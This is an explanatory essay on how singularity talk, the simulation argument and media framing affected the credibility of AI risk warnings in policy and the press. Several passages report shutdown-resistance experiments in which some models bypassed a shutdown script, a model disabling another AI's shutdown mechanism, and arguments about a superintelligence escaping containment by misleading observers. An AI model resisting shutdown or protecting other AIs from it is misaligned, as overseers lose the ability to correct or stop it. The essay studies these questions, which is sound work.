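# How philosophical and speculative framing affected the credibility of AI risk in policy

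## What makes a warning about AI speculative, and how can its credibility be judged?

The idea that machines might escape human control is about as old as the computer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) traces it to the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. Since the early 2010s, philosophers, computer scientists and heads of AI companies have urged governments and journalists to take it seriously. Some argued from general premises about intelligence, and at times also discussed a singularity (a supposed point after which humans can no longer predict the changes machines bring about) or the idea that the universe is a computer simulation. Others cited what existing AI systems did in tests.

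How officials and editors received these warnings does not show whether the warnings were sound, because people in either role can believe a bad argument when someone famous makes it or ridicule a good one.

### The vocabulary

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) concerns a lesser disaster, in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert on the institute's panel put the chance of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 10% if AI advances rapidly by 2030. Reporting this as a 10% chance of extinction would misstate what the experts were forecasting.

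Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, though definitions vary. A superintelligence would far exceed the best human minds in nearly every field.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, but writers define the term differently. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also includes cases where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people could lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. One policy practitioner complained in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) that the term remains "poorly defined to date". On the loosest reading,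 it covers a chatbot that gets round one of its own safety rules. These differences affect credibility because evidence for a mild form of loss of control can be mistaken for evidence of a severe one.

A capability evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI system can do something, especially something dangerous. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for loss of control: a system able to undermine human control, a propensity to use that ability, and a deployment that gives it the access to do harm. A capability evaluation tests for the first condition and provides little evidence about the other two.

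### Framing

In *Framing*, the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) defined framing an issue as selecting some aspects of it and making them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. The selection promotes a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. A text need not do all four, and what it leaves out can matter as much as what it includes.

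Entman's main illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone. With this wording, 72% chose the certain option, but 22% chose it when the experimenters described the same outcome as 400 people dying.

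Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared three manifesto-like texts from different camps in *The Stories We Govern By*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction, fears a superintelligence with the wrong goals and proposes an international halt or strict limits. The investor Marc Andreessen sees the danger in stagnation and regulation, and proposes more technology. The Distributed AI Research Institute starts from harm to marginalised communities and defends their right to refuse a system altogether. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that such stories can narrow the range of policies a government considers. Because they compared only one text per camp, their study shows how this could happen but doesn't establish that it has.

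Entman also cites the sociologist William Gamson's observation that once a term is widely accepted, a speaker who uses a different one risks losing credibility with the audience. An official used to hearing about "safety testing" may therefore discount a visitor who talks about the singularity, even before they discuss the evidence.

### What "speculative" means

The philosophical case for AI risk is based on general premises about intelligence and goals, and its supporters ask whether those premises are true and whether the conclusion follows. The test-based case is based on the measured abilities or behaviour of existing systems, so the questions are whether the experimenters measured the right thing and whether the result holds outside the laboratory.

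A claim is speculative to the degree that it goes beyond what anyone has observed. Such a claim can still be true, and people can hold it responsibly. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) stated flatly that the AI systems of the day posed no existential risk, then examined 29 lines of research that might reduce the risk from later ones.

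In public debate, people often use "speculative" as a criticism. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, describe how critics of a 2023 open letter on pausing AI development accused its backers of focusing on speculative risks while the industry was already doing harm. This criticism concerned priorities as much as evidence. Thin evidence also does not settle what a government should do, because proof may arrive too late to act on. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", in which early action may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting may leave society exposed.

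Warnings based on test results also involve speculation when they predict a future catastrophe, because someone has observed only the result of a laboratory trial and must infer the steps from there to the catastrophe.

### The off switch, put three ways

Take one claim, that an AI might resist being switched off.

In a thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot that must fetch coffee disables its off switch, because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off. The robot doesn't need to fear death to do this, because staying on is useful for almost any goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.

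*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, turns the story into a formal model and finds that its conclusion depends on the assumptions. Let *U* be the value, to a human, of what the robot plans to do. The robot can act at once, which is worth the average of *U*; switch itself off, which is worth zero; or announce the plan and wait, leaving the human free to press the switch. A rational human blocks the plan only when *U* is negative, so waiting is worth the average of max(*U*, 0), which is never less than the value of either other option.

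Suppose the robot puts a 60% chance on *U* = 10 and a 40% chance on *U* = −10. Acting is worth 2, switching off 0, and waiting 6, so the robot leaves the switch alone. If the robot is instead certain that *U* = 10, but the human presses the switch by mistake one time in ten, waiting is worth 9 and acting 10, so the robot again has an incentive to disable the switch.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, also finds gaps in the informal argument. An agent may have several goals, including respect for human wishes, that count against staying on. To support a warning about existential catastrophe, the argument must also cover situations where the agent's own actions would cause one, and such a catastrophe would frustrate many goals. The argument therefore needs strong premises about what the agent values, which the coffee story does not supply.

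A civil servant could perhaps respond to this version of the warning by funding research into machines that stay uncertain about their objectives, or by putting the question to developers. There is nothing to inspect and no threshold to write into a rule. A news editor has a quotable line but no event to report, so the story will probably depend on who said it.

Stating the claim as a forecast gives it a date by which it can be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project that brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were forecasters with strong track records. Participants looked for questions, answerable by 2030, that would shift their views. Among the strongest was whether METR, a group that tests AI models, or a similar body would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities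 such as replicating on its own and avoiding shutdown. Theory mostly did not move the sceptics, but they said real demonstrations would change their estimates.

They would not have changed them by much. At the end of the project the median worried participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic at 0.12%. The institute expected one of its best questions to close about a twentieth of that gap. (Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, also recommended people for the worried group, so the 20% is no guide to what AI experts in general believed.)

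A civil servant can enter a forecast like this in a risk register, set a review date and decide in advance what action a positive answer would trigger. An editor who chooses between 20% and 0.12% for the headline is framing the forecast, as Entman defines the term.

When the claim that AI models resist shutdown rests on test results, it is a claim about particular products. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models. Each model received a list of simple problems and a warning partway through that asking for the next one would run a shutdown script. Some models bypassed the script and kept working. According to Thorstad's account of the results, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 did so in 88% to 95% of trials. When the user's prompt told them to allow the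 shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The strongest wording, which put shutdown above every other instruction, lowered Grok 4's rate to 2%. The models obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it came from the user.

Thorstad accepts that these trials show resistance in some current systems but denies that they show much about catastrophe. Nobody in the experiment was at risk of harm, most of the stubborn resistance came from one model, and researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the effect in three leading models by explaining to them how to comply. He seems right about catastrophe, but the trials refute an older reply, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention, that no AI would resist being switched off unless somebody had explicitly programmed it to preserve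 itself.

This version gives civil servants the most to work with. They can commission a repeat, vary the prompt, or ask a company for its results before a release. But they can be misled if they see the percentage without the prompt. The version is also close to ideal for an editor, because it names products and describes something they did. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) covered a related experiment, in which Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled another AI's shutdown mechanism. The article included a caution from Google DeepMind researchers, who found that such behaviour almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal. It also included a reply from one of the experimenters, whose team's prompts had not stressed the goal's importance. Readers who saw only the headline missed both the caution and the reply.

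### Four levels of official credibility

Governments show how seriously they take a claim by what they do about it, and the steps differ in cost.

1. Officials discuss the claim without ridicule. The Obama administration's report on AI of October 2016 described superintelligent machines slipping out of human control, and judged that the prospect should have little effect on current policy.

2. An official assessment accepts the claim as a risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which grew out of a mandate from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, treats loss of control as a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity. Acceptance here is modest. Bengio and colleagues also record experts who find the scenarios implausible, and a disclaimer warns that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the governments behind it.

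3. A government gives the problem staff or money. Britain's AI Security Institute has measured how well models perform the tasks an AI would need to copy itself to new machines.

4. A legislature or regulator writes the concern into binding duties. Some forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel saw the powers in Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, due to take effect in August 2026, as the earliest plausible route to a restriction on a model's release. The legal ground needs checking each time. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, through an export-control directive. That was certainly binding, but a government can restrict exports without holding any view about loss of control.

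A claim can reach the fourth level in one country while officials in another still do not take it seriously, and it can receive funding before any formal assessment.

### Why the press needs its own yardstick

Newspaper coverage can't be measured by counting budget lines or statutes, and its tone can differ from the government's. The White House's 2016 report was sober, but *White House* (Mlot, 2016), a PCMag article that Fox News also ran, joked about films in its headline and told readers "don't worry about killer robots".

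The number of stories about a claim measures how much attention it gets. Editors may run more stories because they find the claim alarming or because they find it silly, and heavy coverage can do damage. Critch and Krueger suggested that sensational reports drawing on science fiction had deterred some academics from the subject, but they offered this as one of four possible reasons and had no survey to support it.

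Tone is hard to measure by counting positive and negative statements, because a doubt in the fifteenth paragraph does not offset a headline. Entman warned against giving each statement equal weight, since readers take in the dominant frame and miss scattered facts that contradict it.

Reporters' choice of experts also affects which views get covered. Entman notes that before the 1991 Gulf War, American coverage presented a choice between immediate war and sanctions that would probably be followed by war. It hardly considered negotiation because the political elite was not arguing for it. Coverage of AI can likewise be plentiful and look balanced while leaving out other views, if every story pairs the same two kinds of speaker.

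### What else changed

Better framing is only one possible reason why officials came to listen, because AI systems also improved. In 2020, Critch and Krueger said that no deployed AI posed an existential risk. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues were reporting early signs of the capabilities needed for loss of control, though not at levels that would enable it. An official who changed position between those dates may have been responding to this progress rather than to how the warnings were worded.

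The people giving the warnings also changed. Bristow and colleagues report the complaint that people worried about extinction came from a narrow set of elite institutions. The same warning is received differently when it appears in an assessment reviewed by experts from over 30 countries and international organisations.

Money is a third candidate. Effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with the resources available, has been a major funder of work on AI risk. Many of its members believe in longtermism, the view that affecting the far future is a key moral priority. Critics cited by Bristow and colleagues say this camp placed sympathetic people in influential positions. Some in the camp dispute that it had more resources than its critics. Companies also lobby, often against regulation.

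Party politics can change how people receive a claim even when the evidence stays the same. Oldenburg and Papyshev link the accelerationists, who want AI developed without restraint, to advocates of deregulation in the United States, and an election can put such people in office or remove them.

The last category is incidents, which, unlike tests, nobody staged to make a point. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panelists expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale they were asked about.

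Kahneman and Tversky could isolate the effect of wording because they held everything else fixed. Over these years, all of these other factors changed along with the wording, so a warning that gained support after its supporters rephrased it did not necessarily do so because of the new phrasing.

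## How did the singularity and the simulation argument become attached to AI risk?

The idea of a singularity and the warning about AI developed in the same texts, which made it hard to accept one without the other. The simulation argument is a separate philosophical idea that became attached to AI risk mainly because some of the same people wrote and talked about both.

### From Good to Chalmers

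*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good, a statistician who had broken codes alongside Turing in the Second World War, called this process an intelligence explosion. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine before the end of the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

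The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the intelligence explosion its popular name, the singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He chose the name because he thought existing models of the world would stop working at that point. He considered human extinction a possible outcome, and perhaps not the scariest. He also said science fiction writers had noticed the problem first, because their extrapolations kept running into "an opaque wall across the future". Critics who later complained that the singularity came from science fiction could cite this essay, the best known on the subject, as support.

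Many people learned the word "singularity" from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* presented progress in one technology after another as an exponential curve. Kurzweil forecast human-level AI by 2030 and a singularity in 2045. His vision was mostly optimistic, and he expected people to merge with their machines and live enormously long lives. Time magazine's February 2011 cover named 2045 as the year man becomes immortal. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Singularity Is Far*, shared Kurzweil's sympathy for intelligent machines but not his optimism, and complained that Kurzweil would plot anything on a log scale.

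The philosopher David Chalmers tried to improve the argument's reputation in *The Singularity* (2010). He thought academics had neglected the subject, perhaps because of its "highly speculative flavor", and he considered this a shame. The paper distinguishes three senses of "singularity". The loose sense is technological change so fast that nobody can predict the consequences, and the strict sense is a point where speed and intelligence become infinite. Chalmers prefers a moderate sense, which is Good's intelligence explosion. The paper drew 26 commentaries, which he answered in *The singularity* (2012).

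Vinge quotes Good's passage with its proviso that the machine be docile, while Chalmers's quotation stops just before the proviso. Although Chalmers discusses the dangers at length elsewhere in the paper, a reader who knew Good only from that quotation would think Good was purely an optimist.

Forecasts that missed their dates were easy for sceptics to attack. The deadline in Good's forecast passed in 2000. In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who would co-found the Singularity Institute, predicted a singularity by 2021, an estimate he later abandoned. Chalmers criticised such forecasts for extrapolating from hardware when the bottleneck was software. He doubted that human-level AI would arrive within thirty years, but put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

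### The philosophical case, premise by premise

The case starts with the intelligence explosion, which Chalmers breaks into three steps. He argues that within centuries people will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human. Within decades, that will lead to a system more intelligent than any human, and within further decades to one as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse. Each step assumes that nothing intervenes, such as a war, a loss of interest or a ban. Vinge had argued that no law could stop the process, because anyone who ignored the law would gain too great an advantage. Chalmers thinks a government might stop it, though perhaps not indefinitely.

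Whether improvement becomes an explosion depends on how quickly the gains shrink, if they shrink at all. If each generation of machines designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, a hundredfold improvement takes 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines never get more than about 21% beyond their starting point. Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he expects the gains to hold up or grow. His evidence is an analogy with humans, in which Turing's modest advantage in ability over an average person let him design a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance.

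Faster thinking could add to the effect. If computing speed doubles after every two years of work by the designers, and the designers are computers, the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then occur within four years, which is the singularity in the strict sense. Chalmers points out that physics rules this out, though he thinks machines might still far exceed human speed before reaching a limit.

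The second premise is that intelligence and goals are independent. Chalmers traces disagreement over this to David Hume, who thought a perfectly rational being could value anything, and Immanuel Kant, who thought some values were more rational than others. If Kant is right and intelligence brings rationality, an intelligence explosion might also bring a morality explosion, and the machines could be benign. Chalmers leans towards Hume but is not sure.

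The case for AI risk requires only a weaker claim than Hume's, that great intelligence does not guarantee goals people can live with. For example, a machine that valued scientific progress and was indifferent to human existence would pose that risk.

Indifference becomes dangerous because of the third premise, instrumental convergence, which the coffee-fetching robot illustrates. A machine with almost any goal can usually do more if it stays switched on and has extra energy and raw material. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, described a superintelligence that, when told to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a giant calculating device and kills the person who asked. The Singularity Institute warned in its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that an advanced AI might displace humanity as a side effect of using carbon, oxygen or physical space that people need. Thorstad's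 objection to the shutdown argument applies here too, because a machine that also cares about people has a reason not to take the oxygen they need.

Writers often pass quickly over a further premise, that the machine could get its way. Vinge asks readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. In one minute of the masters' time, the prisoner would have nearly two years to think of "helpful advice" that incidentally opened the door. Chalmers considers keeping AI inside a virtual world and observing it from outside, but concedes that a superintelligence would escape, since it could work out what to show its observers to make them release it. Both arguments assume a machine that is already vastly superior, and Chalmers thinks a virtual world might well hold earlier, weaker machines for a while.

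Much of the case for AI risk does not depend on a singularity, and none of it depends on infinite speed, immortality or the year 2045. If machines improved steadily over fifty years, the premises about goals and means would still apply to the machines that resulted. An abrupt jump would be more dangerous because people would have less opportunity to find a bad goal in a weak system and fix it before building a strong one. Chalmers recommended slowing down an intelligence explosion for much the same reason.

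### The simulation argument

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who spent most of his career at Oxford, circulated the simulation argument in 2001 and published it in 2003. It concerns civilisations at a "posthuman" stage, with enough computing power to simulate their ancestors in detail, conscious minds included. Bostrom (2001), in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, argued that at least one of these is true:

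1. Humanity will very probably go extinct before it reaches a posthuman stage.
2. Posthuman civilisations are extremely unlikely to run many simulations of their own history.
3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

In the draft, Bostrom challenged a "transhumanist dogma", the belief that we have a significant chance of becoming posthumans who run such simulations. He argued that anyone who believes this should also believe they are probably in one now. He was not arguing for the third option in particular.

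The published version expresses the reasoning in a formula:

f_sim = f_P f_I N / (f_P f_I N + 1)

- f_P is the fraction of civilisations at our level that reach a posthuman stage.
- f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilisations that are interested in running simulations of their ancestors.
- N is the average number of simulations that each interested civilisation runs.
- f_sim is the fraction of all people with experiences like ours who live in simulations.

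For every real history there are, on average, f_P f_I N simulated ones. The 1 in the denominator represents the real history. The number of people per history cancels because Bostrom assumes it is the same for real and simulated histories.

Suppose one civilisation in a thousand becomes posthuman (f_P = 0.001), one in a hundred of those is interested in running simulations (f_I = 0.01), and each of these runs a million (N = 1,000,000). Multiplying the three gives ten simulated histories for every real one, so f_sim is 10/11, or about 0.91. If each runs only a thousand simulations, f_sim falls to about 0.01. Nobody has measured any of the three inputs. The arithmetic shows how quickly a large N can outweigh small fractions, but it gives no independent reason to think N is large.

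Using this fraction as a person's own odds also requires assuming that someone with no evidence either way should treat themselves as a random member of the whole group.

Bostrom's 2002 paper lists ways that intelligent life might come to a sudden end, with the shutdown of our simulation third and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. He tried to rank the items roughly by probability, but offered the order as a starting point for discussion. He foresaw that some readers would find it "frivolous" to list the simulation hypothesis beside nuclear war, and replied that leaving it out would be intellectually dishonest unless somebody refuted the argument. That is a defensible rule for a philosopher, but the list was an unfortunate way to present AI risk to a minister, because a hostile reader could quote the simulation item to dismiss the one about AI.

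### Does one argument need the other?

No premise of the case for AI risk depends on the simulation argument. If it were impossible to simulate a conscious mind, the simulation argument would fail, but a powerful machine with the wrong goals would be as dangerous as before. If we live in a simulation, such a machine could still kill everyone in it. The case for AI risk does not require machines to be conscious either, and Chalmers sets that question aside by measuring intelligence purely through behaviour.

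There is a weak connection in the other direction. An AI catastrophe could stop a civilisation from becoming posthuman, so a higher risk from AI may mean a lower f_P. Someone who rejects the second and third options is left with the first and should expect extinction, but can't infer the cause from the argument.

The two also lead to very different advice. A paper listed on the website *The Simulation Argument* gives advice that nobody could turn into a safety requirement for an AI company: people should not run ancestor simulations or test whether they are in one, in case either prompts a shutdown.

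Chalmers's paper discusses both the singularity and the possibility that we are simulated, but its argument does not depend on the second idea. That idea appears mainly in a footnote, where he wonders whether our simulators might step in once we start designing systems as intelligent as ourselves. The main text also discusses virtual worlds, but as places to keep an AI while people study it.

### The institute, its conference and its name

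The social link is much stronger. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. In 2006 the institute, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started an annual conference. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* lists its programmes. Bostrom spoke on AI and existential risk in 2006. The 2010 speakers included Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were founding the AI company DeepMind, as well as others who spoke on ageing and on regenerating mice. The 2011 programme had a session on open problems in friendly AI and another on a Russian project called "Immortality 2045".

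Simulation was a small part of this. Of well over a hundred talks and panels between 2006 and 2012, only one has the word in its title, Chalmers's "Simulation and the singularity" of 2009. But some talks discussed the idea without naming it in the title. In 2012 Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, gave a talk called *Why Now?*, subtitled "A Quest in Metaphysics" and transcribed in Tallinn (2012). A commenter in *Singularity Summit talks*, a thread on the web forum Less Wrong, said it used the simulation argument to argue for deism. In *Em Econ, London Style*, the economist Robin Hanson, who was due to appear with Tallinn at a later event in London, gave Tallinn's topic there as the "incredible coincidence" of our being born just decades before a singularity.

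Tallinn was also one of the field's patrons. He co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and gave money to other groups. *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being* (Hecker, 2018) names Tallinn, Thiel, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Reid Hoffman among the technology magnates whose support for research on existential risk was "financial and otherwise". There were so few wealthy backers that one donor's private interests could affect the whole field's reputation. The Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI safety, also has a page on the simulation argument, Alex_Altair's *Simulation Argument*.

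In December 2012, Singularity University, a separate organisation that runs courses on technology, announced that it had bought the conference (Singularity University, 2012). As part of the deal, the institute agreed to drop "singularity" from its name, and in January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MIRI (2013) said the change would avoid confusion between the two organisations. It also cited market research in which researchers said they could feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". MIRI called it an advantage that the new name did not explain in detail what the institute did.

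The announcement did not call the old name an embarrassment, but supporters were blunter. In another Less Wrong thread, *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, one reader was glad that the new name would not give newcomers "all kinds of weird initial associations".

The institute changed its vocabulary partly to seem more acceptable to researchers, but said its mission remained the same. The effect of this change is hard to isolate because the institute was also moving from building a movement to doing research, and had just handed its work on rationality training to another organisation. By July 2022 Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, had given it more than $14.7 million. The new name, the research and the growth of effective altruism may each have helped it get that money.

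### How the press joined the themes

The story that did most to link superintelligence with simulation in the public mind began in a 2010 post on Less Wrong. A user called Roko suggested that a powerful future AI, even one with good aims, might want to have existed sooner, and so might punish people who knew it was possible but did not help build it. Some of those punished might be simulated copies, and since a copy could not tell that it was one, someone reading the post might already be a copy. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it, which made it famous. In July 2014 Slate published David Auerbach's article on "Roko's basilisk" under the headline "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time".

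The basilisk is a poor argument. Once the AI exists, punishing anyone cannot make it exist sooner, so it has nothing to gain. The threat works only under unusual decision theories, in which an agent carries out threats because people in the past might have predicted that it would. Even then, the AI has no reason to threaten people who refuse to give in to blackmail. Yudkowsky later said he had never believed the argument worked, and had deleted the post because he objected to someone spreading an idea they thought could harm readers. The basilisk also differs from the standard warning about AI, which concerns an AI that is indifferent to people rather than one that wants to punish them.

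Musk made the next headline at the Code Conference in June 2016, when he put the odds that we live in "base reality" at one in billions. He reasoned that video games had gone from Pong to near-photographic worlds in forty years and would one day be indistinguishable from reality. In Bostrom's formula, odds of one in a billion require f_P f_I N to be about a billion, and Musk had no evidence for that figure. In the same interview he warned that AI could leave people in the position of house cats, so reporters had both remarks from one speaker, and the one about simulation was more quotable.

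Bostrom got similar treatment, and sometimes took part in it. Christian's Futurism article *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk* introduces him through the simulation argument before getting to extinction. The Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Nick Bostrom: Simulation and Superintelligence* reaches superintelligence after almost ninety minutes, much of it about simulation. These examples show that a person could easily have first heard about AI risk in the second half of a conversation about whether we live in a simulation, but they don't show that audiences believed Bostrom's warnings any less.

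Comparisons with religion go back further. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec had reproduced the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which an unsatisfactory present will soon be transformed into a new world where people receive better bodies. In Kurzweil's and Moravec's versions, those bodies are digital. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) repeats the nickname "the rapture of the geeks" and extends the criticism to existential risk research, which it treats as part of a wider ideology.

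The comparison fits Kurzweil quite well, but it fits Good and Vinge less well, because neither promises that believers will be saved, and Vinge thought the outcome might be terrible. Vinge does sound like a prophet when he says that if the singularity can happen, it will. Chalmers doesn't, because his version is conditional. His method also offers an answer to criticism like Geraci's, since anyone who rejects the conclusion should say which premise is false, and a resemblance to the Book of Revelation doesn't identify one. The resemblance is still a fair reason to check the predicted dates and the evidence with extra care, especially when the person presenting them hopes to live forever.

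### Did any of this reach policymakers?

Singularity talk reached people in government service. Besides Vinge's appearance at the NASA-sponsored symposium, Chalmers discussed the intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at West Point. Someone there asked whether the US government might try to prevent it. The consensus was that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to get there first. These listeners took the idea seriously, but as a reason to race. The Obama administration's 2016 report on AI also mentioned an "intelligence explosion" or "singularity".

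There is little direct evidence that talk of simulation, as distinct from talk of the singularity, swayed policymakers either way. The effect could be larger than it looks, because an official who heard about the basilisk and stopped returning calls would leave no record. Tallinn's career suggests that an interest in simulation did not automatically shut people out. He gave a conference talk on the subject in 2012 and, according to the biography in *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2020* (2020), later served on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI.

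## How did journalists and governments answer the warnings of 2014 to 2018?

In the spring of 2014, national newspapers began covering warnings about superintelligence that had previously circulated at conferences and on web forums. Reporters gave the warnings plenty of space but often made them sound like film plots. Within two and a half years, officials in Washington and London had published polite responses that put off dealing with the warnings.

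### An article about a film

On 1 May 2014 the British newspaper The Independent published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook. They opened with *Transcendence*, a new film starring Johnny Depp, and wrote that although it was "tempting to dismiss the notion of highly intelligent machines as mere science fiction", doing so could be the worst mistake in history.

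They then gave the philosophical case in a few paragraphs. They argued that no physical law prevents matter from being arranged to compute better than a brain does, so Good's intelligence explosion, which Depp's character calls "transcendence", is possible. They mentioned autonomous weapons as a near-term worry and lost jobs as a medium-term one, and wrote that the long-term question was whether anyone could control AI at all. They complained that almost nobody was preparing for AI, though people would prepare if aliens sent word that they would arrive in a few decades. They cited existing products, such as self-driving cars and Siri, as signs of progress, not danger.

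The article gave governments little to act on and proposed no legislation. It said that hardly anyone outside four non-profit institutes, including MIRI, was doing serious research on the problem, and it invited readers to think about what they could do.

The four had published much the same text in the Huffington Post in April, under a headline about complacency that named nobody. The Independent put Hawking's name in the headline and his picture under it. Four days later, *Stephen Hawking is Terrified of Artificial Intelligence* (Alex, 2014), a post on the blog Neatorama, called the article "his op-ed". The post presented the four writers' argument as Hawking's fear and left out the only one of them who worked on AI. The omission did lasting harm, because critics were soon saying that the people giving the warnings knew nothing about AI.

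### Bostrom's book and Musk's demon

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published that July, set out the premises about intelligence and goals described above. It reached the New York Times bestseller list despite being a dense book from a university press. Reviewers mostly took it seriously. The Economist's reviewer thought Bostrom had to pile speculation on conjecture, but also thought the arrival of a second intelligent species would matter enough to deserve hard thought, even if it seemed remote.

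Far more people heard of the book through Elon Musk. In August 2014 he recommended it on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that with AI "we are summoning the demon". In the same answer he called for national and perhaps international regulators to oversee AI, a more concrete request than anything in the Independent article, but headlines focused on the demon remark.

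In December, Hawking warned again about AI, telling the BBC that full AI could end the human race. According to The Conversation's *Is Stephen Hawking right*, the interview covered many topics, including the new software that helped him speak by predicting his next word. Other commentators brought in the term "singularity", which Hawking had not used. In *Professor Hawking's Second Singularity*, the computer scientist David Reid joked that Hawking had taken time off from the gravitational kind of singularity to comment on the technological kind.

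A few writers tried to steer the discussion towards evidence. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) noted that the media were "buzzing" and pointed to a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists. The scientists strongly expected that a machine able to do most human jobs about as well as a typical person would arrive this century, but thought it very hard to say when. Bostrom held a similar view.

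The pictures published with articles about AI risk added to the misunderstanding. Tegmark complained on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which he had helped to found, that such articles usually showed an evil-looking robot carrying a weapon. These images suggested that machines would become conscious or malicious, which was not what worried researchers. The same misconception appeared in policy debate. When the White House asked for comments on AI in 2016, the US Chamber of Commerce replied that fears of rogue AI rested on the idea that machines could become sentient. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote in his own submission that the worry was about systems that pursue their programmed goals "all too well". MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces both submissions.

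Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied thirty years of New York Times articles and found that the paper's coverage of AI had been consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, although worries about loss of control had grown in the years just before their study.

### The open letter

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers and people worried about AI to a conference in Puerto Rico, then published an open letter calling for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial" and to avoid "pitfalls". The letter did not mention extinction or superintelligence, but an attached list of research priorities discussed the control of very capable machines alongside the law, the labour market and weapons. Hawking and Musk signed, but so did Russell, the founders of DeepMind and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research.

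The Guardian reported that experts, including Musk, were calling for research to avoid AI "pitfalls". CNET's headline on the same letter was "Artificial intelligence experts sign open letter to protect mankind from machines". Careful wording could win over researchers, but editors could still present the letter as they chose. The letter also brought in money. Musk gave the institute $10 million within days, and that summer the institute divided most of the first round of funding among 37 research projects. These grants gave academics who had never thought of themselves as worriers a reason to work on the problem.

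### Too far off, or badly put?

Critics objected to the timescale and to the way people presented the danger, often both at once. The two objections need different answers, because a critic may think superintelligence is a century away and still accept every premise of the argument, or dislike talk of demons and still think a machine could get out of control next year.

In March 2015, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, made the best-known version of the objection that the danger was too far off to work on. He said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars, and he considered lost jobs a more pressing problem. The comparison leaves open whether the danger is real, but implies that work on it now would be wasted because nobody can solve the problems of a technology whose design they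 cannot foresee.

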